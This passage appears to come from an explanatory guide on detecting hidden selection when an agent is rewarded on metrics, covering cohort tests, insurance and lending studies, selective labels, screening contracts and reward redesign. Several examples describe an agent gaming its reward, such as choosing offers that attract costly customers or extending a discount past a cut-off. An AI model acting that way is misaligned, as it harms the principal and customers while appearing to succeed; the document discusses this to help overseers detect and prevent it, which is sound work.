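The researchers also had a language model search for better hospital rules, with penalties for exaggerated diagnoses, refusals and delays. Compared with rules designed for profit, the best it found eliminated exaggerated diagnoses, cut refusals from 6.8% to 3.3% of patients and kept about three-quarters of the hospital's funds. The search worked only when it started from a varied set of existing rules, one of which already eliminated the exaggeration. In a longer search, the rules reduced the extra delays for complex patients by about a quarter, but refusals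 rose from 2.2% to 4.9%.

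## Warning signs and tests for hidden selection

A hospital can count the patients it refuses or delays, but a shop or lender usually has no record of the people its agent deterred. The business also may not learn what its new customers are worth until long after the agent has earned its reward. Unit tests like those for the news recommender can check a training method before an agent is deployed. After that, the agent's overseer has to look for selection in the organization's records or run an experiment.

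### Five signs in ordinary records

If the number of customers rises while each new *cohort* (the people who joined in the same month or quarter) is worth less than the one before, the agent may be growing by taking on worse matches. Overall figures can hide this because new customers haven't had time to cause losses. Suppose 10% of a lender's loans default, always in their second year. If the lender made 1,000 loans last year and 3,000 this year, only 100 of the 4,000 loans, or 2.5%, will have defaulted by the end of this year. That figure would be the same if 30% of the new loans were going to default. An overseer has to compare cohorts at the same age, for example by the share that missed a payment within six months. A recession can also make later cohorts worse, so comparing them with customers at a branch where the terms didn't change helps.

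Another sign is that the newest customers are worse than the average one. The shop that used offer B still made an average of about $2 per customer, although the extra customers cost it $33 each. But newcomers can look worse even if recruitment hasn't changed, because many of the worst earlier customers have already left. At a South African lender that Karlan and Zinman describe in *Observing Unobservables* (2009), about 15% of repeat borrowers defaulted, and first-time borrowers defaulted twice as often. It is fairer to compare newcomers with earlier newcomers at the same stage. Insurers need to watch departures instead, since under adverse selection a price rise drives away the customers who cost least to insure.

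Another warning sign is that an offer gets its best response from the people the firm is least likely to approve. Suppose a lender sends 10,000 letters to each of two mailing lists. From the first list, 100 people apply and the lender approves 80. From the second, 400 apply and the lender approves 60. An agent rewarded for applications would choose the second list, even though it produces fewer loans. Those 60 borrowers may also be riskier than they look, as in the credit card mailings.

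If the average improves but no group's result does, that is a sign of a composition effect, which an overseer can measure with the method below.

Finally, an overseer should be suspicious if nobody records who leaves. Einav and Finkelstein's 2023 survey, *Empirical Analyses of Selection and Welfare in Insurance Markets*, describes two findings about American flood insurance that show why. Collier and colleagues found that the average price rose by 91% over six years, while the average claims of insured households rose by less than 4%, so the higher price had hardly changed the pool. But Mulder found that lower-risk people were more likely to let their policies lapse, as with long-term care insurance, so each cohort became more expensive to insure over time, which a study of prices alone would have missed.

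### Splitting a change in an average

Let s_k be group k's share of the pool and y_k its average result, with a prime (′) marking the later period. Then

change in average = Σ (s_k′ − s_k) × (y_k + y_k′)/2 + Σ (y_k′ − y_k) × (s_k + s_k′)/2

The first sum is the composition effect, and the second is the effect of changes within groups. Suppose a service has two groups of users, A and B.

| | A's share of users | A satisfied | B satisfied | All users satisfied |
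|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 90% | 60% | 72% |
| After | 67% | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| After, if both groups had become less satisfied | 67% | 88% | 58% | 78% |

A's share rises by about 27 points between the first two rows, and B's falls by the same amount. The composition effect is 0.267 × (90 − 60) = 8 points, which accounts for the entire improvement. In the last row, the composition effect is still 8 points but the change within groups is −2, so overall satisfaction rises by 6 points even though the service gets worse for everyone.

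The overseer also needs the number of users. If the service began with 1,000 users, 720 of them satisfied, and 400 users from group B left, 480 of the remaining 600 are satisfied. The satisfaction rate has risen from 72% to 80%, but the satisfied users who remain make up only 48% of the original 1,000.

This method detects selection only between the groups the overseer has chosen. If surgeons turn away the frailest patients within a "severe" group, that group's results improve, and the calculation counts the improvement as a change within the group. The groups should also depend on facts recorded before the agent acted. Otherwise, a hospital could exaggerate the illness of its least healthy "mild" patients, moving them into the severe group and raising the average result of both groups without helping anyone.

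### Whether people with more cover claim more

Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié published a widely used test for insurance in 2000. It checks whether, among people who can buy the same policies at the same prices, those who choose more cover go on to have more accidents. Finkelstein's lecture notes write it as two equations:

cover_i = X_i β + ε_i

accident_i = X_i γ + μ_i

Here X_i contains everything the insurer uses to set person i's price. The terms ε_i and μ_i are the parts of the person's choice of cover and accident record, respectively, that X_i doesn't explain. If customers have no hidden knowledge of their risk and insurance doesn't change their behavior, the two terms should be uncorrelated. A positive correlation means that people who buy more cover than expected also have more accidents than expected.

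The test can give the wrong result if it leaves out something that affects the price. Suppose an insurer charges city drivers more because they crash more often, and city drivers buy less cover as a result. If a researcher pooled them with rural drivers, the people with less cover would look riskier, which could hide adverse selection within each group.

Einav and Finkelstein point out that claims are also an imperfect measure of accidents. A driver who must pay the first $200 of any damage will claim for a $400 dent, while one who must pay the first $500 won't. Researchers therefore often count only crashes involving several cars, which are harder to leave unreported.

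Chiappori and Salanié found no evidence of hidden information in French car insurance. In *Asymmetric information in insurance*, Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues later showed that the predicted correlation between risk and coverage holds under much more general conditions, and they found it in a French dataset. Finkelstein reports that riskier people tend to have more health insurance, but not more life insurance.

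A positive correlation can't establish selection by itself, because moral hazard can also produce one. A correlation of zero is also ambiguous, because advantageous selection can cancel out moral hazard. A negative correlation is more informative, because moral hazard can only raise it.

One way to avoid confusing selection with moral hazard is to compare traits that insurance can't change, such as age. At Harvard, for example, the people who stayed in the generous plan were older than those who left. This test works only if premiums don't already vary with the trait, and Harvard's didn't vary with age.

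A large gap in claims between people with and without insurance doesn't show that selection does much harm, either. The harm depends on how much the people without insurance would have valued it above its cost. They must value it at less than the price, or they would have bought it, so Einav and Finkelstein derive a limit:

loss ≤ (price − average expected claims of the uninsured) × number of uninsured people

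In the earlier example of five customers, the price settled at $800, and the two people who went without insurance would have cost an average of $300 to insure. The loss could therefore have been at most $1,000, but it was $400 because each valued the cover at $200 more than the cost of insuring them.

### Using price changes to trace costs

In 2010, Einav, Finkelstein and Mark Cullen published a test that moral hazard doesn't distort. It compares people who bought the same policy at different prices:

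c_i = γ + δp_i + u_i

where c_i is a customer's claims and p_i is the price that customer faced. If δ is positive, higher prices leave the insurer with costlier customers, which is adverse selection. If δ is negative, the selection is advantageous. Everyone in the comparison has the same cover and so the same incentives, which means that a difference in claims should come from who bought the policy. Some people may buy insurance because they plan to use more care once they have it, and the test counts this as selection too.

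With the same five customers, everyone buys at a price of $400 and the average cost is $600. At $800, three people buy and the average cost is $800, so δ is 0.5. Total claims fall from $3,000 to $2,400, so the two people who left would have cost an average of $300 each. An overseer can use this calculation to work out the cost of the customers an agent gained or lost through a price change without knowing who they were.

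The test requires prices that differ for reasons unrelated to the customers. Panhans (2019), which Finkelstein uses as an example, found such differences in Colorado. The law divided the state into areas and made health insurers charge the same rates throughout each one, so premiums could differ between neighboring zip codes on opposite sides of a boundary. Across 32 pairs of these zip codes, the median difference was 15%. A 1% higher premium was associated with about 0.8% higher medical spending among insured people, a sign of adverse selection.

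A firm can also create the price differences itself. Fischer, Frölich and Landmann offered hospital insurance in rural Pakistan at four randomly assigned prices, which let them estimate how costs changed with the price. An online platform's standard A/B test would be a poor way to do this, because divergent delivery could show the two prices to different kinds of people.

Einav, Finkelstein and Cullen applied their test to employees of the aluminum company Alcoa, who could pay extra for more generous health insurance. They found adverse selection, since the employees who still bought the generous coverage when it cost more had higher medical costs. But they estimated that the resulting loss would be less than $10 per employee per year if competition set the price. Correcting it with a government subsidy would have cost society about five times as much as it gained. Panhans, by contrast, estimated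 a loss of about $250 per person per year in Colorado.

So an overseer who finds selection still has to ask whether it is worth fixing. The small figure from Alcoa should not be too reassuring, because it covers only mistakes in pricing the plans that employees could choose. If insurers never offer a kind of cover because they expect it to attract the sickest people, the test can't measure the resulting loss.

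### Separating the offer from the loan

The cost-curve test is harder to use for loans because the interest rate affects repayment. Karlan and Zinman addressed this by separately randomizing the rate offered in a lender's letters and the rate the lender finally charged.

The lender made small loans to low-income workers, typically for four months at about 200% interest a year. In 2003 it wrote to 57,533 former customers who had repaid well, offering rates from 3.25% to 11.75% a month. Of these, 5,028 applied and 4,348 got loans. Loan officers decided whether to approve each person, and how much to lend, without knowing the experimental rates. After those decisions, a computer revealed that 41% of the borrowers would pay a lower rate than their letter had offered.

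| Effect being tested | Rate in the letter | Rate on the loan | Source of any difference in default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | High for some, low for others | Low for everyone | Who responded to each letter |
| Moral hazard | High for everyone | High for some, low for others | The burden of the loan |

The surprises only lowered the interest rate, so nobody responded to a low offer and then paid a high rate. The design depends on borrowers not expecting a reduction, and the evidence suggests they didn't. People who were going to receive a reduction were no more likely to apply, and everyone the lender approved took the loan.

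In a third random choice, the lender offered 47% of the borrowers the same low rate on any loans over the next year, as long as they repaid on time. It told them only after they had completed the paperwork, so the offer could not have affected who borrowed.

The promise of cheap future loans reduced default by 13–21%, which is strong evidence of moral hazard. The interest rate on the current loan had a weaker effect. Cutting it by one percentage point a month reduced the number of months in arrears by about 3%, and this result was only marginally significant.

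The evidence for selection was weak. People who responded to higher offers defaulted slightly more on every measure, but none of these differences was statistically significant. For example, when the rate in the letter was one percentage point higher, the share of loans sent to collection was 0.7 percentage points higher. On average, 12% of loans were sent to collection. The margin of error ranges from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the experiment can't rule out fairly strong selection.

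Everyone in these results had already borrowed from the lender and repaid, so it had probably screened out many of the people who would cause adverse selection. The lender also wrote to 8,000 strangers, but almost none replied. People who accept a high rate may also expect to make less effort to repay. The experiment can't distinguish this from their being riskier to begin with, and the two effects could even offset each other. The findings are therefore compatible with the stronger selection that credit card companies found in mailings to new customers.

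The same design could help explain why the European television company's trial customers were worth less. The company could surprise some people who had signed up for a regular contract by giving them the trial's terms. If these people stayed longer than those who had joined for the trial, the difference would come from selection, because both groups would have had the same terms.

### What nobody learns about rejected applicants

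All these tests depend on outcomes, but a lender sees whether people repay only if it lends to them. Data have *selective labels* when earlier decisions determine whose outcomes anyone can observe. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized this problem for machine learning in 2017, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). The paper notes that medicine has long had a similar problem because doctors confirm a disease only in the patients they choose to test. Courts can observe who reoffends while awaiting trial only among the defendants they release. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from hiring, child welfare and financial auditing.

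Suppose 100 people with weak credit scores apply for a loan. Loan officers interview them all and approve the 20 with the best business plans, and one of the 20 defaults. The plans aren't in the database, so a model trained on these loans learns that people with weak scores default 5% of the time. If 32 of the other 80 would also have defaulted, the true rate for all 100 is 33%. If software using this model replaced the officers and approved everyone, there would be 33 defaults instead of the predicted 5.

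Retraining may not correct the mistake. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which the model accepts only people with a certain trait, all of whom have the same outcome. As in the overspecialization trap, data from accepted people can't correct the model's mistakes about everyone else, and repeated retraining on that data can leave the model arbitrarily far from the right answer.

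De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the database contains everything the decision-makers knew, including information such as the business plans. If officers always reject a certain kind of applicant, there are no outcomes for that kind to learn from.

An overseer can measure how often an agent accepts people from each group because, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, this doesn't depend on outcomes. To find out whether the agent rejects more good applicants from one group than from another, the overseer has to know or estimate how the rejected people would have done.

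### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders often try to fill this gap with *reject inference*, which means estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid. The simplest method counts them all as defaulters. Another assigns them the outcomes predicted by a model trained on accepted applicants, which can carry that model's errors into the next one. A third method, *parceling*, assumes rejected applicants are riskier than accepted applicants with the same score, but the lender has to decide how much riskier.

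Lenders can also give extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones. In the example, officers accepted one in five people with weak scores, so each of the 20 borrowers would count five times. The lender would then expect 5 defaults among the 100 applicants, but the true number is 33. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) explains that this method assumes default doesn't depend on whether the lender accepted the person. That assumption fails here because the officers used the business plans to pick safer borrowers.

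Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, tested several such methods on small loans made in Spain by Monedo, where some of the researchers worked. Their own method leaves out the rejected applicants who differ most from accepted ones, because guesses about them are least reliable, and those who are most similar, because they add little information. It then uses a simple model to assign outcomes to the clearest of the remaining cases, and trains a more powerful model on the enlarged data.

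The method beat the alternatives, but the researchers conclude that reject inference has only "modest potential" to improve credit scoring. They had more success estimating how well an existing model performed. They assigned each rejected applicant a random outcome based on the default risk estimated by an earlier model. They then measured the existing model's performance on all applicants and averaged the results over many repetitions. Using these performance estimates to set the acceptance rate could raise profit by about 8%. This evaluation method relies on the earlier model's risk estimates, but moderate errors in them usually did less harm than ignoring rejected applicants.

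### Accepting a few people at random

Kozodoi and colleagues could check these methods because Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected. In this group, 66% of borrowers fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants the company had accepted in the usual way. A model tested only on the usual borrowers would have looked much better than it was.

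But Monedo's decisions can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 18,047 people it rejected would have fallen behind, the rate among all its applicants would have been only 58%. The random group must have been riskier for some other reason too, perhaps because its members applied at a different time. A lender that tries this should draw the random group from the same pool of applicants, over the same period, as the people it accepts normally.

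The main drawback is the cost of lending to people who are likely to default. Suppose the lender in the example picks 100 people its officers would reject, and lends each $1,000 for a year at 20% interest. If 40 repay nothing and the others pay in full, it loses $40,000 in principal and earns $12,000 in interest, a net loss of $28,000. In return, it learns the group's default rate to within about 10 percentage points. Halving that margin would take 400 loans and cost $112,000. But if the lender trusted the model and approved 8,000 such people, it would lose about $2.2 million at the same default rate.

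The lender has to choose the 100 people by lottery, because loan officers would tend to pick the most promising. Smaller loans would make the experiment cheaper, but they are also easier to repay, as Adams and colleagues found with car buyers. The results would therefore understate the risk of full-sized loans. The experiment can also harm borrowers, since a default can damage their credit records.

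In some fields, random acceptance can't be used. A court can't release possibly dangerous defendants by lottery to improve its data. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling in some of the missing outcomes using cases on which experts consistently agree. This works only if the experts are right.

Even where a lottery is possible, it covers only people who applied. If an agent's advertising put off the safest borrowers, they will be missing from the random group too. To detect this, a lender also has to randomize who receives which offer, as the credit card companies did with their letters.

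## Screening applicants through contracts and scores

Accepting people at random shows a lender how rejected applicants would have done, but it can be expensive. Applicants often know a good deal about their own risk, and a firm can get them to reveal it by offering a choice of contracts. It can also use records to score each applicant's risk. Either kind of screening can protect a principal from adverse selection, but it can also keep out people who need a service or identify customers who are easy to overcharge.

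### Two policies that separate safe and risky customers

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, showed how insurers can learn customers' risks from the policies they choose. Suppose everyone has 100 and might lose 75 of it. The chance of the loss is 50% for high-risk people and 20% for low-risk people, and only the customers know which type they are. People dislike risk, which the example represents by making their satisfaction the square root of the money they end up with:

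expected satisfaction = (1 − p)√(money left without a loss) + p√(money left after a loss)

where p is the chance of a loss. At a fair price, meaning one equal to expected claims, full cover costs 37.5 for a high-risk person and 15 for a low-risk one. But an insurer can't offer both policies, because everyone would ask for the one at 15, and each high-risk buyer would cost 22.5 more than they paid.

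It can make the cheap policy less attractive by limiting what it pays out. If the policy pays c after a loss and costs 0.2c, high-risk people have no reason to choose it as long as

0.5√(100 − 0.2c) + 0.5√(25 + 0.8c) ≤ √62.5

The left side is their satisfaction with the cheap policy, and the right side is their satisfaction with full cover at 37.5. The largest c that meets this condition is about 12.9.

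| Policy | Pays after a loss | Premium | Money left without a loss | Money left after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 75 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Low-risk | 12.9 | 2.6 | 97.4 | 35.3 |

Low-risk people accept the gap in cover because they probably won't have a loss. High-risk people have an even chance of losing 75, so the gap matters more to them than the lower price.

Only the low-risk customers lose from this sorting. The small policy is worth as much to them as having 82.5 for certain. That is more than the 81 that going uninsured is worth, but less than the 85 they would have with full cover at their own fair price. High-risk customers end up with 62.5, the same as if there were no low-risk customers in the market. If all the high-risk customers admitted their risk, low-risk customers would gain about 2.5 each and nobody would lose.

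A small change to the cheap policy can stop it from separating low-risk customers from high-risk ones. Suppose an agent is rewarded for making this policy more popular, and it raises the payout from 12.9 to 20 while keeping the low-risk price. The policy becomes more attractive to low-risk customers, but high-risk customers now prefer it too, and each of them pays 4 for cover that costs the insurer 10.

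### When no set of policies lasts

The two policies can also fail if a competitor offers a single policy that both groups prefer. If 10% of customers are high-risk, full cover for everyone costs an average of 17.25 per customer. A new insurer could charge 17.3, which would leave every customer with 82.7. High-risk people would much prefer this to 62.5, and low-risk people would slightly prefer it to a policy worth 82.5 to them, so everyone would switch.

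This shared policy wouldn't last either. Another insurer could offer a payout of 60 for a premium of 13. Low-risk people would take it, and the insurer would make 1 on each of them. High-risk people would stay with the shared policy, which would then collect 17.3 from each person and lose money because each costs 37.5. Once the shared policy closed, they would move to the newer one, which would then lose about 0.8 per customer.

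Rothschild and Stiglitz call a set of policies an equilibrium if none of them loses money and nobody could add another that at least breaks even. They prove that a single policy shared by both groups is never an equilibrium. A separate policy for each group can be, unless high-risk people are so few that low-risk people would rather share a policy with them than accept limited cover. In the example, no equilibrium exists when fewer than about 15% of customers are high-risk. The threshold rises to about 21% if one insurer can offer two policies and use the profit on one to cover a loss on the other.

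The outcome in such a market depends on how far ahead insurers look. Charles Wilson proposed in 1976 that an insurer would not launch a policy if it expected rivals to respond by withdrawing theirs, making the new policy unprofitable. The shared policy could then survive. Rothschild and Stiglitz doubted that a small firm in a competitive market would think this way. An agent rewarded on its first month's profit would have no reason to consider withdrawals that came later.

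The result also assumes that each customer buys only one policy, and that insurers can enforce this. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later modeled a market in which insurers and customers decide what to disclose about the policies people hold. An equilibrium always exists in that model. Both groups buy the same policy, and high-risk people buy additional cover that their first insurer doesn't know about.

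### Collateral as a test of confidence

Lenders can use collateral the way insurers use limited cover. In the earlier example, a lender charged everyone 25%. Its safe borrowers, whose projects succeeded 96% of the time, only broke even, while its risky borrowers, whose projects succeeded 60% of the time, made an average of 0.45 on a loan of 1.

Suppose a rival charges 10% but asks for collateral worth as much as the loan. A safe borrower can expect to gain

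0.96 × (1.25 − 1.10) − 0.04 × 1 = 0.104

so all the safe borrowers switch. A risky borrower would gain only 0.14 from the rival's loan, because of the 40% chance of losing the collateral, and stays where they are. The first lender now receives an average of 0.75 per loan instead of 1.11. If it raises its rate to 75%, it gets back 1.05, and risky borrowers still slightly prefer its loan, which gives them 0.15. Each borrower's choice now reveals their type.

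Helmut Bester argued in 1985 that such a choice of contracts removes the credit rationing that Stiglitz and Weiss predicted, because a risky borrower who can't get the loan they want can always apply for the one that safer borrowers choose.

Collateral can separate borrowers only if the safe ones own something to pledge. *Asymmetric Information and Fragility in the South African Low-Income Housing Market* (Ebert, 2001) models home loans in which the lender sets the deposit as a share of the loan. Risky borrowers can reduce the deposit by borrowing less, so the lender has to demand a very high share to deter them. In the model, this shuts out all the risky borrowers and some of the safe ones, and the remaining loans are smaller. A poor family with steady work could be refused a loan because it has no savings.

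### Longer loans at an online lender

In *Screening on Loan Terms*, Hertzberg, Liberman and Paravisini (2018) tested whether the length of a loan can also separate borrowers. A longer loan spares people from borrowing again if their finances get worse, so those who expect trouble should be more willing to pay for it.

The researchers studied a change in the loans available at Lending Club, then the largest online lending platform in the United States. It had offered 36-month loans of all sizes, but 60-month loans only for $16,000 or more. In 2013 it lowered that minimum to $12,000 in March and $10,000 in July, without changing its other terms. The researchers compared only people who took 36-month loans before and after the longer option appeared. Both groups had the same contract, so differences in default should come from who chose it. The researchers used loans of other sizes to see what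 else was changing at the time.

After borrowers were given the option of a longer loan, the number of short loans fell by 14.5%, and the default rate on short loans fell by 0.8 percentage points, from about 9.2%. The borrowers who switched would have defaulted about 5.5 percentage points more often than those who kept choosing short loans (0.8 ÷ 0.145). Other estimates put the share who switched at only 6–10%, which would make the switchers even riskier. Yet the two groups looked the same in all the information Lending Club gave its investors.

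The longer loans cost about 3.3 percentage points more a year, so the riskier borrowers paid more. Default rates differed only after the first year, which suggests that the switchers knew they were more exposed to later problems, such as losing a job.

The default rate on short loans was lower because some of the riskiest borrowers had moved to longer loans. To judge the whole change, the lender would need to include those longer loans. Hertzberg and colleagues could not measure selection among them, because some of those customers might not have borrowed at all without the new option.

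### Credit scores at a car lender

A score estimates risk before the customer chooses anything. *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2013) studies the introduction of scoring at the subprime car company that Adams and colleagues examined. Scoring raised profit by about $1,000 per loan, on an average loan of about $9,000.

An earlier draft, *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (2009), explains how. Until June 2001, staff at each dealership interviewed applicants, and every buyer had to pay at least $600 up front. The company then began scoring applicants using their credit histories. It raised the minimum down payment to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest applicants and let safer ones borrow more for better cars. Interest rates hardly varied, since most were already at the legal limit.

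| | High-risk applicants | Low-risk applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who bought a car | Fell by more than half, from almost 25% | Almost unchanged |
| Default rate among buyers | Fell from 70% to 62% | Little change |
| Change in profit per loan | +$1,205 | +$1,059 |
| Change in profit per applicant | Slightly negative | +$595 |

About half the benefit came from lending more to good customers, and a company that used its score only to reject people would miss that half. Each loan to a high-risk buyer became more profitable, but the company made so many fewer of them that it earned slightly less from this group. If handling each loan costs about $1,000, as the company estimated, this small decrease becomes a gain of $105 per applicant.

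These figures compare the year 2000 with the year after scoring began, so other changes could have affected them. The economy had weakened, and adjusting for local unemployment and house prices made the estimated gains larger. The two versions of the study differ on whether scoring replaced local staff's knowledge. The draft found little sign that dealerships' profits became more alike, but the published paper found that they did.

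A firm can also use scores to decide whom to invite. In 2005, Yong Cao and Thomas Gruca proposed mailing the people who are likely both to respond to an offer and to pass the firm's approval checks. For each person, the firm estimates

chance of a new customer = chance of responding × chance of approval if they respond

In the earlier example of two mailing lists, this ranking favors the list that produced fewer applications but more loans. The ranking saves postage and spares people pointless applications, but it doesn't remove risks that the approval check misses.

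### Paying insurers more for costlier members

Sometimes the principal wants to serve costly people, but the agent would rather avoid them. *Risk adjustment* is meant to solve this by using a formula to predict members' costs and paying an insurer more for members with higher predicted costs. Its largest American test is Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a fixed amount for each Medicare member they cover. The insurers must accept everyone who applies in their area.

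Until 2004 the payment depended mostly on facts such as age and sex, which explained only about 1% of the variation in people's medical costs. The government then phased in a formula with 70 disease categories, which explained 11%. But insurers could probably predict at least 20–25%, according to research that Brown, Duggan and colleagues, in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, cite. They explain the problem with three equally common types of people:

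| | Cost of care | Cost of attracting them | Payment before | Insurer's profit before | Payment after | Insurer's profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Cancer in remission | 6 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Cancer in treatment | 13 | 2 | 8 | −7 | 9.5 | −5.5 |

Before risk adjustment, the insurer looks for healthy people, and the government overpays by 3 for each. Afterwards, it looks for people whose cancer is in remission, and the government overpays by 3.5 for each. The insurer's members now look sicker in its records, but it still avoids the people who cost most. The overpayment rises only because costs vary so much among people with cancer. If those costs were 7 and 12 instead of 6 and 13, the overpayment would fall to 2.5. Like rewarding treatment effects, risk adjustment works only to the extent that the principal has the same information as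 the agent.

Brown and colleagues tested this on a survey of Medicare members from 1994 to 2006. Before the change, people who switched to private plans had cost $2,847 less per year than those who stayed in the traditional program, and this gap hardly changed afterwards. The switchers' risk scores rose, closing about a third of the gap with those who stayed, but their costs fell by more than $1,200 relative to what their scores predicted. The researchers found no evidence that the government's overpayments had fallen, and their estimates suggest a rise, although with wide margins of error.

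Private plans couldn't refuse anyone, but they could choose their advertising, extra benefits and doctors. One of the formula's categories combined breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, although breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less to treat than prostate cancer. After the change, women in this category became more likely to join private plans, but men did not. The sickest members were also the most likely to leave. This doesn't prove that insurers planned it, since sick people may dislike plans that limit their choice of doctor.

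MedPAC (2026), which advises Congress on Medicare, estimates that the government will spend 14% more on Medicare Advantage members this year than it would in the traditional program, a difference of $76 billion. It attributes most of this to members who cost less than their scores predict, which raises payments by about 11%, and to insurers that record more diagnoses. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites a government analysis that puts the effect of the extra diagnoses at only 1.5–2%, but that figure doesn't address selection. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) notes that the causes of selection are often impossible to separate, so its estimate measures how much the government overpays, not how much insurers deliberately select members.

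### Drug lists that deter costly patients

An insurer that loses money on a group of patients can make its policy unattractive to them. Geruso, Layton and Prinz (2019), in *Screening in Contract Design*, looked for this in the insurance marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act of 2010. These insurers can't reject people with existing illnesses or charge them more, and the government uses risk adjustment and other payments to make up for the cost of covering them.

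These payments worked for most patients. According to the 2017 draft of the paper, a typical patient taking a certain kind of heart drug cost about $24,000 a year and brought in about $25,000. But a patient taking a drug from a class that includes a multiple sclerosis treatment cost $61,000 and brought in only $47,000.

The researchers compared the marketplaces' 2015 drug lists with those of large employers that insure their own staff and have no such reason to avoid unprofitable patients. For the 5% of drug classes whose users marketplace insurers had most reason to avoid, those insurers were about 30 percentage points more likely than the employers to require special approval, charge patients the highest share of the cost or leave the drug off the list. Patients needing such drugs could pay more than $1,000 a month until they reached their annual limit.

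High drug prices can't explain all of this, because insurers also restricted cheap drugs, including generics, if the people who took them were unprofitable for other reasons. Gaps in drug cover sort patients in the same way that the small payout sorts customers in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model. An insurer that removed the gap on its own would attract patients from all its competitors and lose about $14,000 on each one with multiple sclerosis. Geruso and colleagues therefore describe the problem as a market failure that no single insurer can fix.

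*Screening in Exchanges* (Geruso, 2017) reports that the National Multiple Sclerosis Society complained to federal officials in 2015 that insurers were discriminating by putting every treatment for the disease in the most expensive group. The health department has named this practice as a possible sign of discrimination.

### Card offers for people who misjudge the cost

Contracts can also sort people by how well they understand what they will end up paying. Suppose one credit card charges $60 a year and nothing for late payments, while another has no annual fee but charges $40 for each late payment. Someone who expects to pay late once a year picks the second card, and pays $160 if they are actually late four times. Someone who correctly expects four late payments picks the first. In the insurance example, customers' choices revealed what they knew about themselves. Here, their choices also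 depend on what they get wrong about their own future behavior.

*Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?* (Ru and Schoar, 2016) examined almost a million card offers mailed to a representative group of American households between 1999 and 2011. Less-educated households received more offers with low introductory rates, no annual fee and high charges for paying late or exceeding the limit. More-educated households were more likely to get offers with annual fees, air miles and lower penalties. The pattern held among households with similar incomes and ages, and even among offers from a single bank. When an offer had worse terms, companies tended to put them in small print or on the last pages of the letter.

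The study measured offers, so it doesn't show how much each household lost. Some people may sensibly want low payments now and higher ones later, although Ru and Schoar doubt that this explains penalties that don't depend on how much someone owes.

Attracting people who misjudge costs is risky for the bank too, because they may default when the fees come due. Banks seem to account for this risk. When states increased unemployment benefits, which made borrowers less likely to default, banks sent more offers with low introductory rates and raised their late fees. An agent rewarded for fee income would have less reason to limit such offers and fees.

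### Who is left out, and when that is unfair

People disagree about whether customers should pay for their own risk or share the cost of bad luck. The case for sharing is easiest to make when few customers are high-risk. In the insurance example with 10% high-risk customers, compulsory full cover at a premium of 17.25 would charge low-risk people 2.25 more than they cost to insure and save high-risk people 20.25. Even low-risk people would be slightly better off than with the limited policy. But if half of all customers were high-risk, the shared premium would be 26.25, and low-risk people would be worse off than with no insurance.

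It also matters whether people could have avoided the risk. Few would blame someone for having multiple sclerosis, but a record of unpaid debts may reflect bad luck or choices, and a score usually doesn't show which.

Lenders that use scores also judge applicants by the records of similar people. At the car company, high-risk buyers' default rate fell from 70% to 62% when more than half of them dropped out. If the higher down payment worked only by changing who bought, 76–78% of those who dropped out would have defaulted, and more than a fifth would have repaid. Those who would have repaid lost the chance to buy a car because of other people's defaults. The higher down payment may have spared most of the others another bad debt and the loss of the car.

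An applicant rejected by a lender knows about the decision and may be able to challenge it, but a person who is never mailed a card offer, or who reads an insurer's list of covered drugs and picks another insurer, has no decision to appeal. To find this kind of exclusion, a regulator has to examine the offers themselves, as the studies of drug lists and card mailings did.

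## Changing the reward and the agent's authority

Finding a harmful offer, as the studies of drug lists and card mailings did, leaves the agent with a reason to make another. A principal can remove that reason by changing the reward, and can also limit what the agent may offer.

### When a later count isn't enough

The simplest change is to count customers later, but as with the free first month, this can still reward the wrong offer. Suppose the owner of the shop with the two offers stops awarding a point per sign-up and instead awards one for each customer who is still there after 90 days. By then, 90% of loyal customers and 10% of deal-seekers remain. Offer C below is the one that drew 100 loyal customers and 60 deal-seekers.

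| | Offer A | Offer B | Offer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who stay (1 point each) | 74 | 102 | 96 |
| Customers who leave | 26 | 198 | 64 |
| Reward after subtracting 0.4 points per leaver | 63.6 | 22.8 | 70.4 |
| Value over the year | $7,200 | $600 | $7,600 |

With the later count, the agent still picks offer B, because B brings in the most people who stay and the agent loses no points for the 198 who leave. Subtracting 0.4 points for each leaver as well corrects the choice, and the agent then ranks C first, A second and B last. It now gains an average of 0.86 points from each loyal customer and loses an average of 0.26 from each deal-seeker, so attracting people who cost the shop money lowers its reward.

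Any deduction between about 0.16 and 0.58 points puts the three offers in the right order. With a smaller deduction, the agent prefers B to A, and with a larger one, it prefers A to C and turns down profitable growth.

The agent could still exploit the cut-off, for example by extending the discount to day 91. If that kept every deal-seeker until then, offer B would earn 287.4 points, although the longer discount would cost the shop even more. Subtracting the actual cost of discounts, refunds and support would prevent this.

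### Predicting long-run value from early signs

An owner may have to wait a year or more to learn what a customer costs. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to estimate long-run effects sooner, using two sets of data. One is an experiment that has run only long enough to record early signs, such as repeat purchases. The other is a set of older records that contain both the early signs and the long-run outcome. The *surrogate index* is the outcome that the older records predict for each person:

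surrogate index = E[Y | S, X]

where Y is the long-run outcome, S is the person's early signs and X is what the firm knew about the person beforehand. The estimated effect of an offer is the average index of the people who got it minus the average index of those who didn't.

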